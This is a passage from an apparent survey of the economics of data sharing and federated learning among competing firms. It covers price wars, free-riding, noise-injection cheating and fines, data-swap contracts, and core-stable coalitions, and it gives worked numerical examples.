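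These results cover only two sharing firms. With three firms, two might prefer to compete together against both the giant and the third firm. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz do not examine that case.

### When equal quality starts a price war

Sharing can improve both firms' products and still leave both firms with no revenue if it makes the products equally good. Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan (2024), in *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System*, study two firms that sell predictions and set their own prices. Customers differ in how much they will pay for quality, so a weaker model can sell at a lower price. If both models are equally good, the firms undercut each other until the price reaches zero.

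Their revenue formulas give the following results when the models start with qualities of 0.2 and 0.6 and the best possible quality is 0.9.

| | Qualities | Weaker firm's revenue | Stronger firm's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.119 |
| Only the weaker firm shares | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.196 |
| The stronger firm shares a little in return | 0.35 and 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.169 |
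| Both share everything | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The weaker firm gains even when it gives data and gets none back, because a wider gap in quality lets both firms charge more. The stronger firm's price rises from 0.22 to 0.37, while the proportion of potential customers who buy from either firm falls from 82 to 79 per cent, so the extra revenue comes from higher prices.

Werner and colleagues also design a two-way scheme that neither firm has a reason to leave at any point during training. In each round, the stronger model improves first, with help from the weaker firm's data. The weaker model may then improve, but only as far as it can without pushing the stronger firm's revenue below its level in the previous round. The scheme reaches the Nash bargaining solution (third row of the table) unless the weaker model starts out better than that solution allows.

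In a test on images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images per firm, both firms' calculated revenues were higher than when only one firm shared. The scheme requires the firms to report their models' errors honestly and the stronger firm to agree to help its rival. Customers would be better off if both firms shared everything.

The contrast with Colin-Mourre and colleagues arises because they leave out prices. That suits search engines, and booking sites where the hotel sets the price. Without price competition, two equally good firms can both prosper. Where firms set prices and customers see no difference between products except quality, equalising quality puts both firms' profits at risk.

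### Giving data to soften a rival

A firm may even gain by giving its data to a larger rival for free. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets*, a paper in *Management Science*, models a large generalist firm that has one market to itself and enters a second, where a specialist already operates. For example, the generalist might run a search engine and start selling smartwatches. Data from each market improves the generalist's product in the other.

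If the specialist shares its data with the generalist, every watch the specialist sells improves the generalist's main product. The generalist would lose some of that data if it took customers from the specialist, so it invests less in its own watch and sells fewer, while the specialist invests more and sells more. Both firms earn more than they would without sharing, and the specialist's profit is highest when it shares all its data.

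The result depends on the generalist changing its investment. If both firms' investments stay fixed, the gift only strengthens the generalist, and the specialist loses. A specialist would therefore need some confidence that its rival will cut its investment, because it has to hand over the data before it sees the rival's response. The result holds under several changes to the model, including price competition and a second generalist.

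*The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* gives Mobvoi as a possible example. Mobvoi makes a smartwatch that competes with Google's and requires its users to share their data with Google. But Mobvoi also gets to use Google's servers, so the arrangement might make sense even if it had no effect on competition.

Here the firms gain, but total sales in the shared market fall because the specialist adds fewer sales than the generalist gives up. Watch buyers are therefore worse off. Users of the generalist's main product usually benefit from the extra data, but if data from one market is valuable enough in the other, the contract leaves customers in both markets worse off.

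## Hidden data, free-riding and too little collection

The stability results assume each firm's dataset is fixed and known. In practice, a firm chooses how much data to collect and what to share. It may hide records, send altered or bad ones, take a good model while contributing little, or collect less because it will get its partners' data anyway.

### Declaring less than one holds

A firm can still use the records it hides, but its rivals cannot. In the earlier two-firm example, precision is x/(x + 1), firm 1 has three units of data and firm 2 has one. Suppose now that a pool sends everything it receives to both firms.

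| Firm 1 declares | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 unit | 0.436 | 0.303 |
| Nothing | 0.492 | 0.192 |

The equal-gain contract removes this incentive when the precision curve is concave. The loop-trading method of Bhaskara and colleagues also removes it for firms that do not compete.

### Sending corrupted or low-value data

*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies rival firms that want to estimate the same average. Each firm sends its own estimate to a server, which returns the mean of all the estimates. A firm benefits when its own error falls and when its rivals' errors rise.

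Suppose three firms have 100 records each, and each firm's own estimate has an expected squared error of 1. If all three are honest, the pooled estimate has an error of 0.33. Now suppose one firm sends the average of ten of its records, chosen at random, which has the same effect as adding noise with a variance of 9. The other two firms' error rises to 1.33, which is worse than the 1 they would have had by staying out. The dishonest firm knows the noise it added and can subtract it, so its own error stays at 0.33.

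The honest firms can cut their error to 0.73 by putting 60 per cent of the weight on their own estimates, but the cheat can then add more noise. Dorner and colleagues prove that no equilibrium with a finite amount of manipulation exists, because a firm always gains by adding noise as long as its rivals put any weight on the pooled estimate.

Their remedy is a fine proportional to the squared distance between a firm's number and the average of all the numbers. The server divides each fine among the other firms, so honest firms pay nothing on average. In the example, the cheat gains 1 by raising its rivals' error. If the fine is 0.5 per unit of squared distance, the cheat pays 1.5 on average, after receiving its share of the others' fines. With three firms, any rate above one third makes honesty an equilibrium.

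Dorner and colleagues also tested fines on neural networks that classified handwritten characters and tweets. When fines were high enough, participants did best by adding almost no noise to their updates. In the handwriting test, 90 per cent of honest participants paid less than 0.006 on average, while the heaviest noise raised the model's loss by 0.042. Taking the median of the updates instead of the mean did not solve the problem by itself, because a cheat could do the same damage by adding more noise.

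If firms cannot use money, the server can return a noisier estimate to any firm whose number looks suspicious. This deters only firms that use the server's estimate. A firm that relied entirely on its own data could sabotage the others without harming itself, so the proof requires every firm to give the server's estimate some weight. Dorner and colleagues had omitted this condition and discovered the omission when they used a language model to translate their results into Lean, a computer proof checker.

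Fines can fail badly when firms cheat together. Suppose two of the three firms agree to add 3 to their numbers. The average moves by 2, so each cheat is 1 away from it and the honest firm is 2 away. At a rate of 0.5, the honest firm pays 1.5, the cheats collect 0.75 each, and the honest firm's estimate is off by 2. Dorner and colleagues expect fines to work against small groups of cheats but do not prove it. They also warn that an honest firm with unusual customers may pay heavily. Such a firm might decline to take part, even though its data could be what the others most need.

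Data can also be poor without anyone tampering with it. If only the owner of a dataset knows how good it is, firms with good data may leave the collaboration. Suppose three firms could reach accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 per cent alone, and a joint model's accuracy is its members' average plus 4 points. All three together would reach 74 per cent, so the best firm leaves. The other two would reach 69 per cent, so the second leaves too. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* proves a similar result, that in equilibrium either nobody is willing to collaborate or only the owner of the worst data is. Payments can restore the full group. Without payments, random checks on quality can make full participation an equilibrium with high probability, though not necessarily the only one.

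### Taking a good model and giving little

A firm may hold plenty of good data and contribute little of it. Suppose four delivery firms each have 100 measurements of the same road delay, and a single firm's estimate has a variance of 4. If they share everything, the variance falls to 1. If one firm shares only 25 measurements, its own variance is still 1 because it can use the 75 it withheld, but the other firms' variance rises to 1.23. The free-rider saves the cost of preparing 75 measurements without losing any accuracy.

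Blum and colleagues measured how easily a firm could free-ride in federated averaging, the standard method, in which a server averages the participants' model updates. Four simulated firms, each with 1,600 training images of handwritten letters, aimed for 70 per cent accuracy. When one firm used only a quarter of its images, it still reached the target in 94 per cent of runs. No firm training alone reached it with half its images or fewer. An alternative method, which requires less from firms already close to their targets, cut the free-rider's success rate to 45 per cent. This makes free-riding riskier, but a firm may still be tempted if it can succeed almost half the time.

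*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) ties the quality of the model a firm receives to the amount of data it contributes. A firm that contributes no more than it would have collected alone gets a model no better than its own data could produce. Beyond that amount, the accuracy gained from each extra record is worth slightly more than the record costs, until the firm receives the best model the pool can train. The server can lower a model's accuracy by training it on less data or adding noise, but in equilibrium it never has to, because every firm contributes enough to receive the best model.

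### Collecting less because others will collect

The same mechanism also addresses under-collection. In a simplified formula that Karimireddy and colleagues use, a model trained on m records might have an accuracy of 0.95 − 2/√m. Suppose perfect accuracy is worth $1 million to each of three firms, and a record costs firm A $1,000 to collect, firm B $2,000 and firm C $8,000. The formula then gives these results:

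| | Records collected by A, B and C | Accuracy | Utility (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm alone | 100, 63 and 25 | 75%, 70% and 55% | 650, 572 and 350 |
| Open pool | 100, 0 and 0 | 75% for all | 650, 750 and 750 |
| Accuracy tied to contribution | 200, 139 and 63 | 85% for all | 650, 572 and 350 |

In an open pool, everyone receives all the data. Firm A stops at 100 records because the next one would cost $1,000 and the added accuracy would be worth less. Another record would cost B and C even more, so they collect nothing. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that when firms share one task and their records are interchangeable, only the firm with the lowest collection cost ever collects, and the pool ends up with no more data than that firm would have gathered alone.

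All three firms would be better off if they collected 125, 10 and 2 records, for utilities of 654, 759 and 763. But B's ten records would cost it $20,000 and earn it less than $7,000, so B would not collect them without a binding agreement. If the firms can make such an agreement, all three together form a blocking coalition against the open pool.

Tying accuracy to contribution more than doubles the data collected, but leaves every firm with exactly the utility it would have alone. The gains go into a better model, which helps the firms' customers. Since the firms themselves gain nothing by joining, they have little reason to stay. Firms A and B could collect 50 records each, swap them all and earn 700 and 650. This pair would block the mechanism of Karimireddy and colleagues, who check only that no single firm does better alone.

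The basic mechanism also requires that someone can verify each firm's costs. If A could falsely report a cost of $8,000 per record, it would collect only 59 records and its utility would rise to about 763. A second version handles unverifiable costs by letting firms keep some of the gains in return for honest reports.

Rewarding contributions with a more accurate model is most useful when no firm could afford the project alone. If ten firms each face a cost of $40,000 per record, none would collect anything alone or in an open pool. When the accuracy each firm receives depends on its contribution, each could collect about 20 records and receive a model with 81 per cent accuracy. But collecting nothing is also an equilibrium, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the platform commit to contributing some data itself.

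The waste can be larger when firms' data is useful to some partners and not to others. Blum and colleagues study firms that want to meet an accuracy target with as few records as possible. Suppose 100 clinics and one central hospital each need the equivalent of 1,000 of their own records. A hospital record is worth a tenth as much to each clinic as one of its own, and the same is true in reverse. The clinics' records are useless to one another. The hospital could meet everyone's needs by collecting 10,000 records. In equilibrium it collects none, because the clinics collect 1,000 each and their 100,000 records give the hospital ten times what it needs.

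No coalition blocks this outcome, because the hospital already meets its target for free and the clinics cannot help each other. Blum and colleagues prove that with k firms, even the best equilibrium can require about √k times as much data as necessary. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* shows that even with only two firms, this ratio can grow without limit as the error they will accept shrinks.

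There may also be no equilibrium. In another example from Blum and colleagues, three firms are arranged in a ring, and a sample from any firm gives both that firm and the next one all the information they need. Samples from any two firms therefore satisfy all three. But one of those two firms always comes right after the other, so it can rely on the other's sample and stop collecting. With fewer than two samples, some firm misses its target and has to start collecting again.

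### Swapping the smaller amount

Hakim and colleagues propose a contract that needs neither payments nor degraded models. Each pair of firms swaps equal numbers of records, up to the smaller of the two amounts they collected. If firm i collects m_i records at a cost of c_i each, it ends up with

t_i = m_i + the sum of min(m_i, m_j) over all other firms j,

and its utility is b_i(t_i) − c_i × m_i, where b_i is a concave payoff from the total.

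A firm that collects less than its partners receives a record from each of them for every record it adds. If K firms, including itself, are at or above its level, collecting one record fewer costs it K records. The firm is therefore willing to collect until an additional record in its total is worth only c_i/K. For firms A, B and C, this gives the following totals:

| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
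| **Firm A** | 100 | 159 | 208 |
| **Firm B** | 63 | 100 | 131 |
| **Firm C** | 25 | 40 | 52 |

The algorithm fixes one firm at a time, starting with the least willing:

1. Set K to the number of firms that remain, and find the firm with the lowest total in that column.
2. Give it that total, or the total of the firm fixed just before it if that is higher.
3. Remove the firm and repeat.

With K = 3, firm C has the lowest total, 52. It collects a third of this, about 17 records, and receives about 17 from each of the other two firms. With K = 2, firm B is next, with a total of 100. It receives 17 records from C, and the remaining 83 come equally from A and B, so B collects about 41. Firm A also has a total of 100 and collects about 41. The time this procedure takes grows as the square of the number of firms.

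Hakim and colleagues prove that the result is an equilibrium and that every firm likes it at least as much as any other equilibrium. They work with the firms' totals instead of the amounts they collect. When the other firms have higher totals, firm i needs to collect fewer records to reach any given total, and raising its total further costs less. Firm i therefore has more reason to raise its own total when the others' totals are higher. Games with this property, called supermodular games, have a highest equilibrium, and here each firm also benefits when the others' totals rise.

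How much the firms earn depends on which equilibrium they reach. If ten firms all have A's cost, any common amount from 10 to 46 records each is an equilibrium. A firm that goes above the others gets only its own extra records, and a firm that drops below them loses ten records for each one it cuts. Each firm earns 740 at 10 records and 811 at 46, which is the most that ten identical firms could each get. Someone has to coordinate the firms to reach 46.

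The contract works less well when the firms are unequal. Firms A, B and C earn 709, 667 and 534, or 1,910 in total, compared with 2,150 in the open pool. The swap requires C to spend $139,000 on 17 records that A could have collected for $17,000. The contract's advantage is that A gains from taking part, which it does not in the open pool.

### When the swap contract works

To run the algorithm, the pool needs each firm's totals for every K, which depend on the firm's costs and payoff. If the pool can make each firm collect the amount the algorithm recommends, no firm gains by misreporting when the others are truthful. A firm that overstates its willingness to collect has to collect more but gets nothing extra from firms below it, while one that understates it receives less. Weaker enforcement is also enough, where the pool refuses data to firms that supply less than recommended and gives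 no credit for extra records.

If the pool can only make recommendations, a firm can gain by lying about its need for data. In an example from Hakim and colleagues, each record costs 1 to collect. Firm 1 gains 100 if it ends up with ten records, and firm 2 gains 20 if it ends up with eight. If both report honestly, firm 1 collects six records and firm 2 collects four, which gives firm 1 a utility of 94. If firm 1 claims to have no use for data, the algorithm recommends that firm 2 collect eight. Firm 1 then collects five, swaps them for five of firm 2's, and gets a utility of 95. Firm 2 spends 8 instead of the 4 it would have spent if firm 1 had been honest.

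Hakim and colleagues consider lies by one firm at a time, but their argument extends to groups if the pool enforces the amounts. A group's lies don't affect firms that the algorithm fixes before the first point at which it would fix a member of the group, under either the true or the false reports. If the member that would be fixed first under the true reports collects more because of the lies, it loses for the same reason as a single firm that overstates. Otherwise, the member fixed first under the false reports gets no more than it would under the true reports. At least one member therefore gains nothing, although the others might compensate it with data outside the pool.

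Hakim and colleagues prove that, if the firms keep to equal swaps, no other amounts of collection would make one firm better off without hurting another. This doesn't hold when firms can agree on uneven terms. If C collected 20 records instead of 17 and received everything A and B had, all three would be better off, with utilities of 711, 670 and 593. Groups can therefore gain by leaving the swap contract for uneven terms, so it is not core-stable unless the firms are identical.

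Some of the results also weaken when certain pairs of firms refuse to trade. If firm 1 trades only with firm 2, and firm 3 starts collecting more, firm 2 may collect less because it gets more from firm 3, which leaves firm 1 worse off. Different firms may prefer different equilibria, so there may be no equilibrium that is best for everyone. The same can happen when firms collect so few records that rounding matters. In both cases, modified algorithms still find an equilibrium such that no other outcome is better for every firm, and honest reporting is still optimal if the pool enforces the amounts.

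The contract also assumes that all records are genuine, equally useful and distinct. It leaves out competition, so a firm never loses when its partners' models improve.

### Competitors that generate data

*Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Huynh and Pham, 2026) adds competition to a similar problem. Firms train a shared model and decide how much synthetic data to produce for it with generative AI. Producing more improves the model but uses computing power and strengthens rivals.

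The CoCoGen+ framework makes firms that contribute less compensate rivals that contribute more. It measures each firm's contribution by its model's predicted loss, given how much data the model trains on. Suppose one firm's predicted loss is 0.4 and its rival's is 0.6. If competition harms the first firm by 0.3 per unit of this gap, the harm is 0.06, and a compensation rate of 0.2 returns 0.04. The rate cannot exceed what any firm gains from its rivals' extra effort, so compensation generally covers only part of the harm.

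Nguyen and colleagues prove that each training round has exactly one equilibrium if firms can generate any amount of synthetic data within set limits. In simulations with ten firms and moderate competition, raising the compensation rate from its lowest to its highest setting increased the data generated by 107, 91 and 33 per cent on three image datasets. But when every firm generated the maximum of 24,000 images, total utility was lower than with no synthetic data, because the costs of generating the images and training on them exceeded the benefits.

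The server bases payments on the expected effect of each firm's data, so a firm that exaggerated how much data it had generated could collect compensation it had not earned. Two firms could also exaggerate together and share the proceeds. Nguyen and colleagues check that no firm gains by changing its own amount of data and that none ends up with negative utility, but a group of firms might still do better by training its own model.

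### Stability based on false reports

An exchange that is core-stable according to the firms' reports may not be stable if those reports are false. Suppose each firm can serve only one partner. Firm 2 claims its data is worth 0.8 to firm 1, but it is worth only 0.2, and firm 3's data is worth 0.5. The pool pairs firms 1 and 2. Once firm 1 has trained on firm 2's data and learned its actual value, it would rather swap with firm 3, which has no partner and would accept.

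Small errors in the pool's utility calculations have a limited effect. If all the firms declare their full datasets and each calculated utility is within $5,000 of its true value, no coalition can make every member more than $10,000 better off. The exchange is then in the approximate core.

Hidden data is different because the firms in the pool don't know which exchanges are possible. When sharing is free and a single firm hides data, full exchange of the declared data is still stable. The hider already has everything, so it will not join a coalition, and the others have nothing new to offer one another. If two firms hide useful data, everyone could gain if they revealed it, so the exchange is no longer stable. It may last anyway if neither hider knows about the other's data.

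### What a pool can check

A central pool that receives raw records can count them, check for duplicates and test whether they improve a model, so it has most of what it needs to enforce the amounts in a swap contract. But it cannot detect records that a firm never submits, and fabricated records may pass its checks if they resemble real ones closely enough. Hakim and colleagues leave open whether firms would still report honestly if they could submit fabricated records.

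In federated learning, the server receives only model updates. It can measure how far an update is from the others, but an honest firm with unusual customers may send updates that look just like a saboteur's. Testing each update on held-out data helps only if that data includes customers like these.

Costs are sometimes easy to check. Karimireddy and colleagues note that anyone can estimate what it costs to drive a test car or have an image labeled.

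To find hidden records, auditors would have to inspect the firm's databases. In the two-firm example at the start of this section, firm 1 gains 0.036 by declaring one unit instead of three. If auditors inspect firm 1 one time in ten and always find hidden data, the fine would have to exceed 0.36 to deter hiding, which is nearly all of the 0.40 the firm earns by being honest. More frequent audits would allow smaller fines, but each audit gives outsiders access to the data the firm was reluctant to share.

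## Coalitions that train one shared model

Firms that exchange data each train their own model, but in ordinary federated learning all members of a coalition share one. A hospital that joins a coalition cannot ignore a partner whose patients are unlike its own, because the shared model has to fit both. More data can therefore make a member worse off, so the simple argument that nobody would leave a full exchange no longer applies.

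### Stable groups and stable models

Stability can apply to the way firms divide into groups or to the model itself.

If each group trains its own model and each firm cares only about who is in its own group, the firms are playing a hedonic game. A division of the firms into groups is core-stable if no set of firms could form a new group in which every member does better. The hedonic game leaves out competition for customers, which would make each firm also care how good the other groups' models are.

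A model shared by all the firms is core-stable if no group of them would gain by replacing it with another model. Researchers usually count only large gains.

A small example shows why firms might prefer to split up. Three delivery firms have five measurements each of the delay on their routes, and each measurement has a variance of 10. The true average delay is 20 minutes for firms 1 and 2 and 23 minutes for firm 3. The table gives the expected squared error of each firm's estimate.

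| Groups | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 together | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 together | 3.25 | 2 | 3.25 |
| All together | 1.67 | 1.67 | 4.67 |

Joining the other two more than doubles firm 3's error, because the pooled average is 2 minutes too low for it. Firms 1 and 2 each do better in a coalition of all three than alone, but better still as a pair. The only core-stable division puts firms 1 and 2 together and leaves firm 3 by itself.

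Firm 3 may not realise that it is unusual, because with so few measurements, a 3-minute gap between its average and that of the other two firms could easily be due to chance.

### When firms pool and when they separate

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, study firms in this position. Each firm knows how much data everyone has, but not how far its own true average lies from the others'. Let μ be the average variance of a single measurement and σ² the variance of the true averages across firms. If a group has N measurements in total, firm j, which holds n_j of them, can expect a squared error of

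μ/N + σ² × [(N − n_j)² + the sum of n_i² over the other members] / N².

The first term is noise, which shrinks as the group collects more data. The second is bias, which grows as more of the data comes from other firms.

For M firms with n measurements each, the formula simplifies to

σ² + (μ/n − σ²)/M.

A firm's error alone is μ/n. If that is larger than σ², every additional member lowers the error, and the only core-stable division has all the firms in one group. If it is smaller, every additional member raises the error, and the firms all separate. The switch comes at n = μ/σ², however many firms there are. With μ = 10 and σ² = 1, it comes at ten measurements:

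| Measurements per firm | Alone | Two together | Three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Now suppose firms 1 and 2 have 5 measurements each and firm 3 has 25. If all three pool their data, the noise term is 10/35 = 0.286 for everyone. Firm 3's bias term is (10² + 5² + 5²)/35² = 0.122, so its error is 0.408, slightly worse than the 0.4 it gets alone. Firm 1's bias term is (30² + 25² + 5²)/35² = 1.265, so its error is 1.551. This is lower than the 2 it gets alone but higher than the 1.5 it would get with firm 2 alone.

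Firm 3 would like one small partner, which would lower its error to 0.389. But the small partner would have an error of 1.72, so it would leave to join the other small firm. The small firms therefore pair up and the large one stays alone.

Some hedonic games have no stable division, for instance when preferences form a cycle. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that an individually stable division always exists when firms come in two sizes. In such a division, no single firm wants to move to a group that would accept it. The division they construct is not always core-stable, and they leave open whether a core-stable one exists for every mix of sizes.

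### Letting each firm adjust the model

Firms lose less from pooling if each can blend the shared model with its own. For three firms with 25 measurements each, the best blend gives a firm's own data about 81 per cent of the weight. The firm's error is then 0.32, compared with 0.4 if it trains alone and 0.8 if it uses the shared model without blending. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that with the best blend, no firm has a higher expected error in the group of all firms than alone.

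A group may still want to leave, as in their example of three firms with 30 measurements and one with 300:

| Arrangement | Each small firm's error | Large firm's error |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0.333 | 0.0333 |
| Small firms together, each blending | 0.278 | 0.0333 |
| All four together, each blending | 0.280 | 0.0326 |
| All four together, with a separate weight for each partner | 0.269 | 0.0326 |

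The small firms would leave the four-way blend because the large firm supplies 77 per cent of the shared average. If a small firm could choose the weights, it would put only 7.5 per cent on the large firm's estimate and 5.8 per cent on that of each other small firm. The large firm has ten times as much data, but its estimate is an uncertain guide for a small firm mainly because the firms differ, and more data cannot remove that difference.

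When each firm can weight every partner separately, the group of all firms is core-stable whatever their sizes. A firm can always give an unhelpful partner a weight of zero, so it can't do better in a smaller group. Full exchange was stable for the same reason, and in effect the firms are training separate models again. They also have to reveal more, because each needs to see every partner's estimate and not just the average. The result concerns expected errors, so a firm that is more unusual than it thinks will put too much weight on its partners and may still lose by joining.

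### A shared model that no group would replace

Sometimes the firms need a single model, for example because a regulator will approve only one. Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues ask which model the firms should choose in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (2022). They measure a firm's utility as a fixed reference loss, slightly higher than the worst available model's loss, minus the firm's actual loss. A group of k of the n firms blocks a model if another model would multiply every member's utility by at least n/k, and at least one member's by more than n/k.

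With three firms, a pair can break away only if each gains 50 per cent, and a single firm only if it triples its utility. This stability condition is far weaker than the core used for data exchange. A shared model could count as stable even if it gave a firm a utility of 0.3 when the firm could reach 0.9 with its own model. But with a smaller factor, a stable model would not always exist. If n firms each want a different model and their utilities always add up to 1, some firm gets at most 1/n when it could have had 1. The condition does favour breakaway groups in one respect, because they can pick any model, including one they could not find with their own data.

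If utilities are concave in the model's parameters, as in linear and logistic regression, the model with the highest product of utilities is stable. If the firms switch from it to any other model, the ratios of their new utilities to their old ones add up to at most n, the number of firms. A group of k firms could block the original model only if each member's ratio were at least n/k and at least one were higher, but then those k ratios alone would add up to more than n.

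One aim is to stop a firm with bad data from spoiling the model for everyone else. Suppose firms 1 and 2 each have a loss of 1 under model A and 10 under model B, while firm 3, whose data is very noisy, has a loss of 1,000 under A and 900 under B. The average and worst losses are both lower under B. With reference losses of 12, 12 and 2,000, the firms' utilities are 11, 11 and 1,000 under A and 2, 2 and 1,100 under B. Firms 1 and 2 therefore block B, and nobody blocks A.

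However, this depends on the reference. If firm 3's reference were 1,001, its utility would be 1 under A and 101 under B, and it would block A by itself. Two pools with the same losses could therefore have different stable models.

Ray Chaudhury and colleagues also tested their training method, CoreFed, which gives more weight to firms with low utility. In one test, three participants trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and two of them had noise added to their images. Ordinary federated averaging gave utilities of 3.28, 3.30 and 1.42, and CoreFed gave 3.26, 3.27 and 1.95. The participant with the noisiest data gained 0.53, while the others lost 0.02 and 0.03. The tests compared CoreFed's model only with the averaged one, so they do not show whether two participants would have done better training a model together without the third.

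When firms train a neural network, their utilities are not concave, and the 2022 guarantee covers only small changes to the model. Ray Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, show why the guarantee cannot be extended much further. Suppose a model is a single number between 0 and 1, and it is useful to firm 1 only near 0 and to firm 2 only near 1. Any choice of model gives at least one firm no utility, so no rule can promise every firm a fixed fraction of its best utility.

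The proportional veto core is based on firms' rankings of the possible models. A group of firms can veto a share of the models equal to its share of the firms. A stable model always exists, and a striking-out procedure finds one. With three firms and nine candidate models, each firm in turn strikes out the two it likes least among those left. Any of the three survivors is stable. If two firms both prefer certain models to a survivor, neither has struck those models out, because it would have struck out the survivor first. The pair struck out four others, so both firms can prefer at most four models to the survivor.

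The guarantee is stronger for larger groups of firms with similar preferences. If 70 per cent of the firms agree completely, the chosen model is in roughly the top 30 per cent of their ranking. With ten firms, the guarantee for a single firm is only that the model is not in the bottom tenth of its ranking.

In a test with 100 participants whose data differed widely, every participant ranked the chosen model above at least 85 per cent of the candidates, compared with 79 per cent for ordinary averaging. The candidates were all variations on the averaged model, so a high rank does not mean that a firm would stay in the coalition. Adding poor candidates would also raise the chosen model's rank without improving the model.

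### What payments add

Payments can keep a firm in a group whose model doesn't suit it well. In Hasan's *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026), a coordinator earns money from each group's model and pays the members. Hasan looks for Nash-stable groupings, in which no single firm wants to switch groups or work alone. A group cannot refuse a newcomer.

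Dividing a group's value equally can fail this test. Suppose a strong firm produces a value of 6 alone, a weak firm 2, and the two together 7. The weak firm joins the strong one to get 3.5, the strong firm leaves to get 6, and the weak firm follows it again. If the strong firm could refuse, the two would stay apart. A core-stable grouping always exists under equal division, and a method like the one Tang and colleagues use for rivals' revenue finds it.

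Hasan's alternative assigns each pair of firms a number that is the same for both firms. A firm's utility is the sum of its numbers with the other members of its group. When a firm moves to a group it prefers, the total over all pairs that share a group rises by the firm's gain. The total cannot rise forever, so the moves eventually stop at a Nash-stable grouping. The coordinator can afford the payments if they never exceed what a group produces.

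Such a grouping need not be core-stable. Suppose the number is 1 for the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}, 1.5 for {1, 3}, −2 for {1, 4} and {2, 3}, and 0 for {2, 4}. If firms 1 and 2 form one group and firms 3 and 4 form the other, no firm wants to move on its own, but firms 1 and 3 would both gain by leaving together.

To test the scheme, Hasan trained a model on CIFAR-10 for every group that four simulated participants could form, in five random set-ups. Participants had between 800 and 3,200 images each, with different mixes of categories. A model's value was 10 times the number of group members, multiplied by the amount by which its accuracy exceeded 10 per cent, minus costs.

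| Arrangement | Average total value |
|---|---|
| Best possible grouping | 20.7 |
| All separate | 20.1 |
| Clusters chosen by a standard method | 18.2 |
| One model for all four | 15.3 |

The pairwise payments led to the best grouping in all five set-ups, while equal division had no Nash-stable grouping in three of them. But in three set-ups the best grouping had everyone training alone, and in the other two only one pair worked together. The experiment is better evidence against forcing very different participants into one model than for the value of forming coalitions.

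The comparison also favours the coordinator. Under the pairwise scheme, a participant that trains alone is reimbursed only for its costs, and the coordinator keeps the rest. This could suit a company that hires data owners, but rival firms would own their models and keep the value. When Hasan cut the value of accuracy to a fifth, the best stable grouping fell short of the best possible one by up to 22.5 per cent. The coordinator must also know what each group could produce, and finding this out took 375 training runs per set-up for just four participants.

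Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem*, deal with groups directly by using the least core, which sets payments to minimize the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied group. They say this removes any incentive to break away, but it can do so only if the core is not empty. Suppose three firms can produce 10 together, any two can produce 8, and one alone produces nothing. The least core gives each firm 3.33, so each pair gets 6.67 and could still gain 1.33 by leaving.

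### Rewarding the firm that contributes most

In an exchange, a pool can reward a large contributor by sending it more data than the others receive. A pool that gives everyone the same model cannot do this, and its largest contributor often gains least. In Donahue and Kleinberg's four-firm example, joining with separate weights cuts a small firm's error by 19 per cent and the large firm's by 2 per cent. *Models of fairness in federated learning* (2021) proves that if plain pooling leaves no member worse off than alone, the ratio of a small contributor's error to a large one's is at most the ratio of the large one's data to the small one's.

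A coalition can give more weight to the larger firm's data when training the model. In a weighted version of the 2022 rule, a firm with 60 per cent of the total weight is guaranteed 60 per cent of its best possible utility. Changing the weights has no effect if all the firms want the same model.

The pool can also give smaller contributors a worse model instead of using payments. *Aequa* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) does this by matching the width of each participant's network to its contribution. If firms can exchange money, everyone can have the best model and the smaller contributors can pay for it. *You Get What You Give* (Murhekar, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the payment each firm receives equal to its Shapley share of the total payoff minus the payoff it gets from the model. These payments always add up to zero.

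Suppose a model is worth 6 to each of two firms, A and B, if trained on A's data alone, 2 if trained on B's alone, and 7 if trained on both. Without payments, A gains 1 compared with working alone and B gains 5. The total payoff is 14. A's data adds 12 to the total if it is added first and 10 if it is added second, so A's Shapley share is the average, 11, and B's is 3. B therefore pays A 4, which raises A's gain to 5 and lowers B's to 1.

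The scheme strengthens the incentive to contribute, and can strengthen it too much. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, prove that firms never reach the highest total utility under it if each contributes something but holds some data back. The Shapley share gives credit for what a firm's data would add to small groups, and data is worth more to them because they have little of it. With one version of their payoff formula, 1 − 1/(1 + total data), three identical firms and a cost of 0.03 per unit of data, the results are:

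| | Data per firm | Payoff per firm | Utility per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 4.8 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Shared model, no payments | 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Shared model, Shapley payments | 5.9 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Highest total utility | 3.0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The firms are identical, so no money changes hands, but a firm that contributed less than the others would have to pay them. In this case, the firms would be slightly better off with free-riding than with this payment rule, although their customers would get a worse model.

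The payments can also leave a firm worse off than if it had trained alone. Suppose X's own data is worth 8 to it, Y's data alone would be worth 8.5 to X, and both together are worth 9. X's data is useless to Y. The Shapley rule credits X with only (8 + 0.5)/2 = 4.25 of its own payoff. X must pay the remaining 4.75 for an improvement of 1, so it would do better to leave. This happens because the rule divides the whole value of the model, including what X could have achieved by itself.

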